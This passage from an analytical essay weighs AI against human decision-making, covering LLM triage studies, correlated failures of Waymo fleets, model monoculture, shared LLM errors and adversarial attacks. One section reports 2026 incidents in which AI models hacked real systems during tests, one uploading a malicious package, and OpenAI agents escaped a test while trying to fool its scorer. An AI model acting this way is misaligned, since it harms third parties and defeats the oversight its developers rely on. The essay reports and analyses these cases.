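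In another part of the study, closer to the purpose of triage, the researchers counted how many of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss appeared on each list at the triage stage of 18 teaching cases. A preview version of o1 listed most of them, but not significantly more than physicians did.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objects that the study doesn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. If the 25 it got wrong at triage were mostly old people, or people who spoke little English, a hospital with many such patients should expect accuracy much lower than 67%.

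### An asthma attack and an exam format

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises people on how urgently they need care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing it with 60 vignettes, or short written cases. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with findings such as laboratory results and one without. Three physicians decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor in the coming weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department at once. For half of the vignettes, the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring answers.

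The researchers then presented each vignette in 16 ways, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative played the symptoms down. Of the 960 responses, the ones about emergencies got the most attention, because 52% of them were under-triage, meaning that ChatGPT Health rated the case as less urgent than it was. It also overestimated urgency, telling 64% of the patients who only needed rest at home to do something more, such as book an appointment (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

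The 52% stands for 33 responses out of 64, and all 64 came from four vignettes about two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The study's published *Peer Review File* gives the breakdown, along with a later test of four textbook emergencies:

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 32 | 28 |
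| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

In its response to one asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient's breathing was failing. It then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

One of the journal's reviewers rightly complained that the 16 versions make the test look bigger than it is, because most of the variations barely changed the answers. Thirty-two responses to nearly the same asthma attack are strong evidence of how the product handles that case, but very weak evidence about emergencies in general. Weighting all six conditions equally would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to about 17%. Neither figure estimates how many real emergencies the product misses, since nobody chose the conditions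 to match what people ask about.

A relative's reassurance mattered only in the borderline cases, where two answers were acceptable. In those cases, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of responses when someone played the symptoms down and in 3.3% when nobody did. Of the 40 departures, 21 were toward less urgent care. But only 3 of the 480 borderline responses were less urgent than the physicians would accept, so the relative's remarks led to very little unsafe advice in this test.

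Another irrelevant detail, normal laboratory results, may have had a larger effect. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with the number of a suicide helpline. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without laboratory results and in none of the 16 versions with normal ones, although blood tests don't measure the risk of suicide. Across seven such patients, the researchers found no rule that explained when the banner appeared.

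OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated that objection. The original prompts resembled an exam. They required the model to answer with one of four letters and use only the information in the message, and they didn't let it ask questions.

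The first version of the reply, from March 2026, attributed much of the failure to this format. Across 17 new scenarios, five models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when they received ordinary patient messages without the exam rules. The difference was most striking in the asthma case, where three of the models recommended emergency care in 10 of 75 attempts when they had to choose a letter and in all 75 when they could answer in their own words.

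The current version adds an experiment with the original 60 vignettes and six models, and the result partly reverses:

| Format | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam format | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Here the models did worst when they could answer freely, partly because of the scoring. Every free answer that counted as under-triage advised the patient to see someone the same day. That falls between "at once" and "within 24–48 hours", and the scorers had to choose one or the other. Many free answers also depended on something the patient had to check first, but the test consisted of a single message, so it ended before the patient could report back.

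So the exam format doesn't explain the failures in general. Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that the same medical facts can produce an under-triage rate of 17% or 50%, depending on how the question is asked and how the model must answer, which makes any single figure hard to trust. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT Health in their region, so they couldn't test it and can't show that an ordinary conversation would have saved the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues show that ChatGPT Health, as it was in January 2026, gave dangerous advice about one kind of emergency when asked in one way. Neither study had nurses or doctors triage the vignettes for comparison, so neither shows whether people would have made fewer errors.

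All these messages were also more complete than what most patients would write. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes another *Nature Medicine* study, in which Andrew Bean and colleagues had ordinary people consult chatbots about medical scenarios. The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they received the whole scenario. Participants who questioned the same chatbots named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who didn't use a chatbot. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the details a patient leaves out.

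A larger test found mostly the opposite error. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), and 97% of all their errors rated a case as too urgent. Overrating urgency is safer when someone is alone at home with a chatbot than in a waiting room, where moving one patient up the queue moves others down.

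The missed psychiatric emergencies resembled the asthma attack in that the chatbots often detected that the patient was getting much worse, but gave a less urgent rating because a standard warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. Emergencies without the textbook sign are a plausible real counterpart to the unusual cases in the worked example. The chatbots' confidence was high for all 23 misses, so it did not help identify them.

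### When doctors write the answer key

Vignettes can't show how a system performs on the real mix of patients, so records from actual emergency departments should be better evidence. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) used records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Seven language models rated the patients on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale of urgency, and the researchers compared these ratings with those the hospital's physicians had given at the time. The models matched the physicians' ratings for between 34% of patients (Grok) and 59% (DeepSeek), and on average they rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

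These figures can't show that a model is better than the physicians, even if it is. Suppose physicians rate 15 of 100 patients wrongly. A model corrects 12 of those mistakes, repeats the other 3, and makes 3 new ones. The model then rates 94 patients correctly, and the physicians rate 85 correctly. But the test counts the physicians' ratings as the right answers, so they score 100% by definition, and the model scores 85% because it agrees with them on only 85 patients. It could score 100% only by repeating all 15 of their mistakes. The physicians' rating is a proxy label here, much as cost was a proxy for need in the American hospital software.

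A model's disagreement with physicians is still some evidence that the model is wrong, because the physicians saw the patients and the models had only a short written summary. The fast version of GPT-5 predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted, and it is unlikely that most of those admissions were mistakes. But the Thessaloniki study didn't follow the patients afterwards, so nobody can tell in which cases the physicians were wrong.

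Later outcomes can help show whether a model or clinicians better judge how urgently patients need care. In Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, GPT-5-mini read notes on pairs of children from 228,104 emergency visits in California and judged which child in each pair was more urgently ill. It agreed with clinicians' triage ratings 73% of the time. The clinicians' ratings better predicted which child the hospital would admit, 91% to 85%, but the model did at least as well at predicting which child would stay longer in intensive care and which would die within 30 days.

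Doctors decide whom to admit, and a triage rating may influence them, so admission partly measures whether clinicians agree with one another. The clinicians' lead over the model disappeared when the outcome was death, which doesn't depend on their agreement in that way, though there were only 217 pairs. The comparison may still overstate the model's performance, because it read notes that doctors wrote after triage.

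The same study shows that a change in the mix of patients can affect accuracy. When choosing between an infant and a teenager, the model was right 89% of the time if the infant was sicker, but only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, if the teenager was. Clinicians also tend to favour younger children, but the model did so more strongly. It was also less accurate than an older model had been with adults in a similar test, possibly because models are trained on much less text about sick children. A hospital that relied on the adult results would therefore overestimate the model's accuracy with children, especially teenagers.

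### Do language models withstand shift better than older methods?

Lee and colleagues tested whether triage methods still work in a new hospital and in later years. For the first test, they gave each method cases from one Korean hospital and had it rate patients at another. For the second, they used American records, giving each method cases from 2014–2016 and having it rate patients from 2017–2019.

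| Method | Accuracy at a new hospital | Accuracy in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45.4% | 58.6% |
| XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method | 35.1% | 59.3% |
| BioBERT, an early medical language model, with a small network | 48.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o without examples | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o with the 40 most similar past cases | 71.8% | 67.8% |

GPT-4o, when given similar past cases, did far better than the other methods at the new hospital. It under-triaged 18% of patients there, while XGBoost under-triaged 57%. In the test across years, it only tied with BioBERT. The older methods had just 689 patients to learn from in the Korean test, so their poor results may be due to the small sample as much as to the change of hospital. The table shows which method did best after a shift, but it doesn't show how much accuracy each method lost because of the shift.

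Still, this supports premise 4, because a hospital that wants a language model to follow local practice can show it a few dozen of its own past cases, which is much easier than building a new model. But those cases contain the hospital's own triage decisions, so a model that learns from them may also learn the staff's mistakes. In the American records, GPT-4o also assigned the most urgent level less often than nurses did, so a model can adapt well to a new hospital on average and still fail the few patients who can't wait.

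### What a trial would have to measure

All these hospital studies used old records, so none of them changed which patient a nurse saw first. The Boston and Thessaloniki researchers both call for prospective trials, in which a hospital uses the system on new patients and records what happens to them. A good trial would compare the system with the triage nurses it might replace, and would count deaths and late transfers to intensive care instead of agreement with the nurses.

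It would also have to report errors separately for different kinds of patient. Suppose the invented system is tested in a trial where clinicians triage 1,000 patients and AI triages another 1,000, with 5% of each group unusual. AI makes 39 errors and the clinicians make 67, so AI does better overall. Among the 50 unusual patients in each group, however, AI makes 20 errors and the clinicians make 10. A hospital where a quarter of patients are unusual could apply these rates to its own patients, much as Waymo's researchers adjust the human crash rate for location. It would find that its clinicians would make fewer errors than AI, so it should keep them.

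This works only if the researchers know which differences between patients matter. A breakdown by age and sex would not have revealed the problem with asthma. It also works only when the change is in the mix of patients. If the link between signs and outcomes changes, the error rates for each kind of patient change too. A hospital can guard against that by regularly checking some of the system's ratings against what later happened to the patients. The hospital also needs staff who have kept up their triage skills and can take over when it has to switch the system off, as Michigan did.

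## Correlated failure

Even a trial like that would count errors one at a time. According to premise 5, that is enough, because total harm rises and falls with the error rate. The premise is weakest when many decision-makers err together, which is called correlated failure. AI is especially prone to this because copies of one system can replace thousands of people who would each have made separate mistakes.

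### Why equal error rates can carry unequal risk

Suppose a system makes $n$ decisions, each with probability $p$ of being wrong. Score a wrong decision 1 and a right one 0, so that the total is the number of errors. One decision has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If any two decisions have correlation $r$, each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs adds $r\,p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total, which comes to

$$\text{Var} = n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)r]$$

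The expected number of errors is $np$ whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures how far a typical total strays from the average, can change enormously. For 1,000 decisions:

| Decision-maker | Error rate | Correlation | Expected errors | Give or take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent humans | 5% | 0 | 50 | 7 |
| AI | 1% | 0 | 10 | 3 |
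| AI | 1% | 0.1 | 10 | 32 |
| AI | 1% | 1 | 10 | 99 |

With a correlation of 1, the AI has a 99% chance of getting all 1,000 decisions right and a 1% chance of getting them all wrong.

The number of errors can't fall below zero, so "10, give or take 32" means that most batches have few errors and a few have many. For example, the AI might make no errors in ten batches of 1,000 decisions and about 109 in the eleventh. Independent humans would make five times as many errors overall but would almost never make 109 in one batch. Someone who tested the AI on a single batch would probably see no errors.

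Correlation doesn't change the expected harm if each error does the same harm regardless of the others. The AI then does a fifth of the humans' harm on average, and premise 5 still holds. Correlation matters when errors make one another worse, as they would if a hospital had to correct 50 triage errors in one night with too few beds and doctors. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of errors in a batch. Expected harm is then the variance of the number of errors plus $(np)^2$, which is about 2,550 units for the humans, 1,100 for the AI with a correlation of 0.1, and 10,000 for the AI with a correlation of 1. The AI remains the better choice until the correlation reaches about 0.25, so a large gain in accuracy can outweigh a fair amount of correlation.

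### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the car sometimes has a remote worker confirm its choice before moving. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks early on out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

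This time many cars requested help at once, and the requests piled up. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a blackout raises that to 100, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 20 minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Waymo eventually suspended the service. At least 63 times, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith adds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others,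 so answering requests in the order they arrived may not have been enough to clear the jam.

Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the outage, which was large enough that police directed traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay at home. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company apologised and said it had adjusted its software and emergency procedures. It wouldn't say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car.

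The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars usually did the right thing. They aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because one car may have crossed dozens of signals before it stalled. But even a low error rate would have done little to help the patient waiting for the ambulance, since one stalled car can block everyone behind it.

It is sensible for a single car to ask for advice at a dark signal, and testing cars one at a time would probably not have revealed a problem. The trouble arose because 1,500 cars relied on the same staff on the same evening. Human drivers got stuck in the blackout too, but none of them had to wait for a shared office to answer before moving. If anyone made a moral error, it was the people who kept a procedure designed for a small fleet without checking that it would work for a large one. Smith calls the conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable", and notes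 that a year earlier a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past these buses after stopping for them. Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form it used to notify the regulator, NHTSA, of a recall.

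Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no problems with school buses until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way, so it drove on.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the fault. They installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and said it had caused no collisions.

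A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses is a danger only on her own route, but a single software release gave 3,067 cars the same fault. Unlike in the blackout, nothing triggered the fault everywhere at once. A car had to meet a stopped bus and misjudge the situation, so the violations were spread over several weeks and engineers had time to notice them.

The violations continued after the correction. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that it had counted 20 citations from the start of the school year to 1 December. By mid-January the count was 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district asked Waymo in November to keep its cars off the road while pupils were boarding and leaving buses, and was still asking in January.

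At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the Waymo and one just behind it, and nobody crashed.

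In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the software fix was adequate and what had caused the later school bus incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). In an earlier statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo's safety chief said that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

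A recall query is an inquiry, and NHTSA may not find against Waymo in this one. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the correction was almost a year. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the correction even though the monthly rate had fallen by more than 70%. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed. They also can't tell whether Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally more often than human drivers do. Waymo's safety board looked at how often humans do this before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give the figures.

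### One applicant, every employer

Waymo's cars share faults because they share a supplier. Unrelated organisations can also have correlated failures if they all buy the same software or closely similar products. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has about one chance in ten million of being rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same software, with the same 20% error rate, and it scores her the same way each time, her chance of being rejected everywhere is one in five.

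Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that rejecting the same person everywhere is a moral problem even when the reason is merely arbitrary. One employer's silly rule does an applicant little harm because she can go elsewhere, but if every employer uses it, she is shut out of a whole field of work without justification. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether shared components cause systems to fail the same people. Systems with shared training data did so more reliably. Results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

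Monoculture might also lower the overall quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithms are accurate enough that each firm does better by using them, whatever the other does. Yet the two firms would hire better people in total if both kept their human evaluators.

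A small example shows how this is possible. Two firms take turns hiring one candidate each from a pool of three, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the candidates correctly half the time and otherwise puts them in random order. The algorithm does the same but is correct 53% of the time. Two firms with separate human evaluators hire people worth 2.54 in total on average, while two firms that share the algorithm hire people worth 2.53. The second firm gains from having its own ranking because its evaluator may still find the best candidate if the first firm overlooked her, whereas an error in a shared ranking can lead both firms to overlook her.

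The loss is tiny, and it disappears if the algorithm is correct 55% of the time. So a more accurate shared system doesn't always improve decisions overall, but one that is much better than people usually will. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of welfare in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models of hiring. Even when the loss in total quality is small, the person whom everyone rejects can lose a great deal.

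### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Buying from different suppliers would help if their products made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. For pairs drawn from 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

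Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Comparing the models with random guessing overstates how alike they are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who fall for a trick question also tend to give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues had no humans answer the questions, so their figures don't show that language models are more alike than people are. But they cite Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

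Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They started from a standard formula for how much two models' errors overlap beyond chance:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. If two models with 90% accuracy made independent errors, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 91%, then $k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions. If a hospital used one of these models to check the other, both would be wrong in 55 cases out of 1,000, rather than the 10 expected with independent errors.

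Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar ability from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

They also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). An organisation that relies on one AI system to catch another's errors may therefore miss the errors that both make.

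These models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the questions were multiple-choice. More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Answering legal questions is closer to what courts do, but it is still very different from sentencing someone.

### The cybersecurity tests of 2026

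In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. The company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had been told their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

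A flaw shared by the tests, rather than by the models, could explain why models from different companies fail in the same way. If someone tells a skilled hacker that every target is fake when the targets are real, the hacker will probably break in, whether the hacker is Claude, Gemini or a human security consultant. If that is the explanation, the failures are correlated because of the situation, and the remedy is to disconnect the tests from the internet.

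The false briefing only partly excuses the models' behaviour. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done, but it judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. A careful consultant would have stopped to ask. The false briefing is an even weaker explanation for the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, since those agents had escaped from their test while looking for ways to fool its scorer.

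To measure how much the tests are to blame, researchers could give several models and some human consultants the same false briefing and the same clues that the targets were real, then count how many stop. If nearly all the humans stopped and nearly all the models carried on, the models would share a fault that people lack. A list of break-ins can't show this because it omits every run in which a model noticed the clues and stopped.

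### Repairing a shared fault

One advantage of a shared fault is that developers can correct it everywhere at once. Waymo decided to correct the school-bus fault and had installed the fix on all 3,067 affected cars 18 days later. Nobody could retrain that many human drivers as fast, and many of them would forget the lesson.

A company can also restrict a whole fleet before it has a full solution. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, so it tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. According to an NHTSA recall notice, all the affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, while Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

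How much this helps depends on how quickly the harm builds. With the school buses, early violations gave Waymo a chance to act before any child was hurt. In the blackout, most of the harm happened within hours. Waymo's later updates to its cars may prevent another jam, but they came too late for the ambulance that couldn't get through.

The ability to update every car at once also spread the school-bus fault. And a correction may be incomplete. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis that could drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Similar incidents later led California to ban Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Developers can reduce the risk by installing a new release on a few vehicles and waiting before they update the rest, although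 a fault that appears only in a rare situation could still go undetected.

### Human errors are correlated too

The calculation at the start of this section made humans look better than they are by assuming that they err independently. For decades many doctors, who had learned from the same books, advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increased the risk of sudden infant death. In the mid-twentieth century, American banks refused mortgages to people in Black neighbourhoods, so every lender in town could turn a family away. Soldiers also commit the same wrong when they follow the same unlawful order.

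If human decisions also have a correlation of 0.1, people with a 5% error rate make 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, give or take 69. They then make more errors on average than the AI in the table, and their error count is less predictable. The objection from correlated failure therefore holds only if AI errors are substantially more correlated than those of the people AI would replace. That seems likely when one company's software replaces thousands of independent drivers, but it's less obvious when a model replaces officials who all had the same training and answer to the same boss.

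Even so, people who share a mistaken belief usually differ in how they act on it. Some doctors will have ignored the advice about babies, and their patients' results could help show that it was wrong. Copies of one AI system may all act the same way when given the same case, which would leave no different results to compare.

### Would mixing systems help?

Suppose an institution divides 1,000 decisions equally among ten AI systems, each with an error rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 between errors on its own decisions. The expected number of errors is 10, the same as if one such system made all the decisions. With one system, the standard deviation is 32. With ten systems whose errors are independent of one another, it falls to 10. But if errors by different systems have a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation is 24, and most of the reduction is lost.

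Hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues also suggest that mixing models helps, but only partly. Each of 20 firms advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If all the firms share one model, they pick the same quarter, and the other 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

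In a more realistic version, each firm hired one person and applicants chose among their offers. Applicants who found work did best when all the firms shared a model, because those who got offers tended to get several. Of the arrangements that used language models, firms did worst when they all relied on one model picked at random, and best when each used a recent model from a different company. The recent models made similar mistakes, but they were accurate enough to make up for it. An institution that adds weaker models for variety may therefore lose more in accuracy than it gains in independence. On the Colombian legal questions, a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

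Mixing models also doesn't prevent failures in other things that suppliers share. Smith points out that if the blackout had taken down wireless communications, Waymo's cars could not have received any remote help. A rival's robotaxis running different software could still stop in the same intersections if they needed remote help and used the same mobile network.

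## Adversarial exploitation in weapons and other contested settings

The San Francisco blackout was an accident, but in war, crime and fraud, some people want a decision to go wrong and can study the decision-maker to learn how to cause that. Weapons face more of this adversarial exploitation than almost any other technology, and the best-known argument that machines would behave better than people is also about weapons.

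### Arkin's case for armed robots

In 2010 Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argued that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. By an autonomous weapon he means one that, once it has a task, can pick a target and attack it without further human involvement. His main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops serving in Iraq:

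| Survey finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced an ethical situation in which they didn't know what to do | 28% | 31% |

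About 10% of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants by needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so, and troops who had lost a team member committed more violations.

Arkin thinks robots could do better for six reasons. They need not feel fear or anger. They need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when unsure of a target. They could have better sensors, and combine information from many sources faster than a person can. They could avoid the habit of fitting new evidence to an expected story, which he believes contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

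The second reason is the most interesting, because it would apply even to a robot that recognised targets no better than a soldier. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint, and the guard thinks it is carrying a bomb with probability $p$. Shooting an innocent driver does harm $C$, and failing to stop a bomber does harm $L$. Shooting has the lower expected harm when $pL > (1-p)C$, so when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

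If the bomb would kill only the guard, and he values the driver's life as much as his own, he should shoot once he is more than 50% sure. If the bomb would destroy only a robot, and losing the robot counts as a twentieth of a life, the threshold rises to about 95%. Many innocent drivers would survive because of that difference.

The advantage of being able to sacrifice a robot shrinks if soldiers or civilians are behind it. This advantage also doesn't require autonomy, since a remotely controlled robot can be sacrificed too. Arkin himself cites the abuse of remotely piloted drones as a problem, so removing the danger to the operator evidently isn't enough to prevent wrongful killings. An enemy who learns that robots are set to fire only at 95% certainty also has a good reason to approach in civilian clothes.

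In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin argues that a robot that complies with the laws of war better than soldiers do would save noncombatants' lives, and that there might then be a moral imperative to use it. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in cities should use precision-guided bombs.

Arkin's evidence supports premise 2, that humans err often and from causes that machines lack, although the survey measured attitudes and admitted mistreatment, not unlawful killings. He has much less evidence for premise 3. His laboratory had built a prototype and tested it in simulation, work he calls "baby-steps", and he lists telling combatants from noncombatants as an unsolved problem. He expects future robots to outperform soldiers, but "not soon and not easily", and at first only in narrow situations in wars between states.

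Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, looting, punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage, and says these ways of thinking are alien to AI. A robot may well have no wish for revenge, but punishing a population is often a government's policy, which a robot that feels nothing could carry out very efficiently.

### When an opponent chooses the cases

Suppose AI errs on 1% of ordinary cases and 90% of attacked ones, while humans err on 5% of ordinary cases and 10% of attacked ones. If opponents attack a share $a$ of all cases, the error rates are

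$$\text{AI: } 0.01(1-a) + 0.90a = 0.01 + 0.89a$$

$$\text{Humans: } 0.05(1-a) + 0.10a = 0.05 + 0.05a$$

They are equal when $0.84a = 0.04$, so when $a$ is about 4.8%.

| Share of cases attacked | AI error rate | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 18.8% | 6.0% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the unusual patients in triage, but hospitals can estimate how many unusual patients they will get. In contested settings, the share of cases that are attacks depends on opponents, who are likely to attack more often when attacks work.

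Suppose a smuggler gains $100,000 by getting a shipment past an inspection, and disguising it costs $20,000. Against human inspectors, the disguise works 10% of the time and brings in $10,000 on average, so it isn't worth the cost. Against AI, it works 90% of the time and brings in $90,000 on average. A port with human inspectors would therefore see almost no disguised shipments. If the port tested the AI on its old records, it would find an error rate of about 1%, but disguised shipments would start arriving after it switched to AI.

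Attacks become even cheaper per target when many sites use copies of the same AI. If finding a disguise that fools one AI inspector costs a million dollars, and 10,000 ports use the same AI, the attack costs $100 a port. Someone who wanted to corrupt the human inspectors at 10,000 ports would have to approach each of them separately, and any of them might call the police. This is another case of correlated failure, but here an attacker causes the failures deliberately and can choose when they happen.

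An AI system's error rate in a contested setting depends partly on who wants the system to fail, how much they would gain, and how long they have had to study it.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

A system can perform very well on average and still fail badly under attack, and the clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games by steering KataGo into positions where it blundered badly, not by playing well themselves. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

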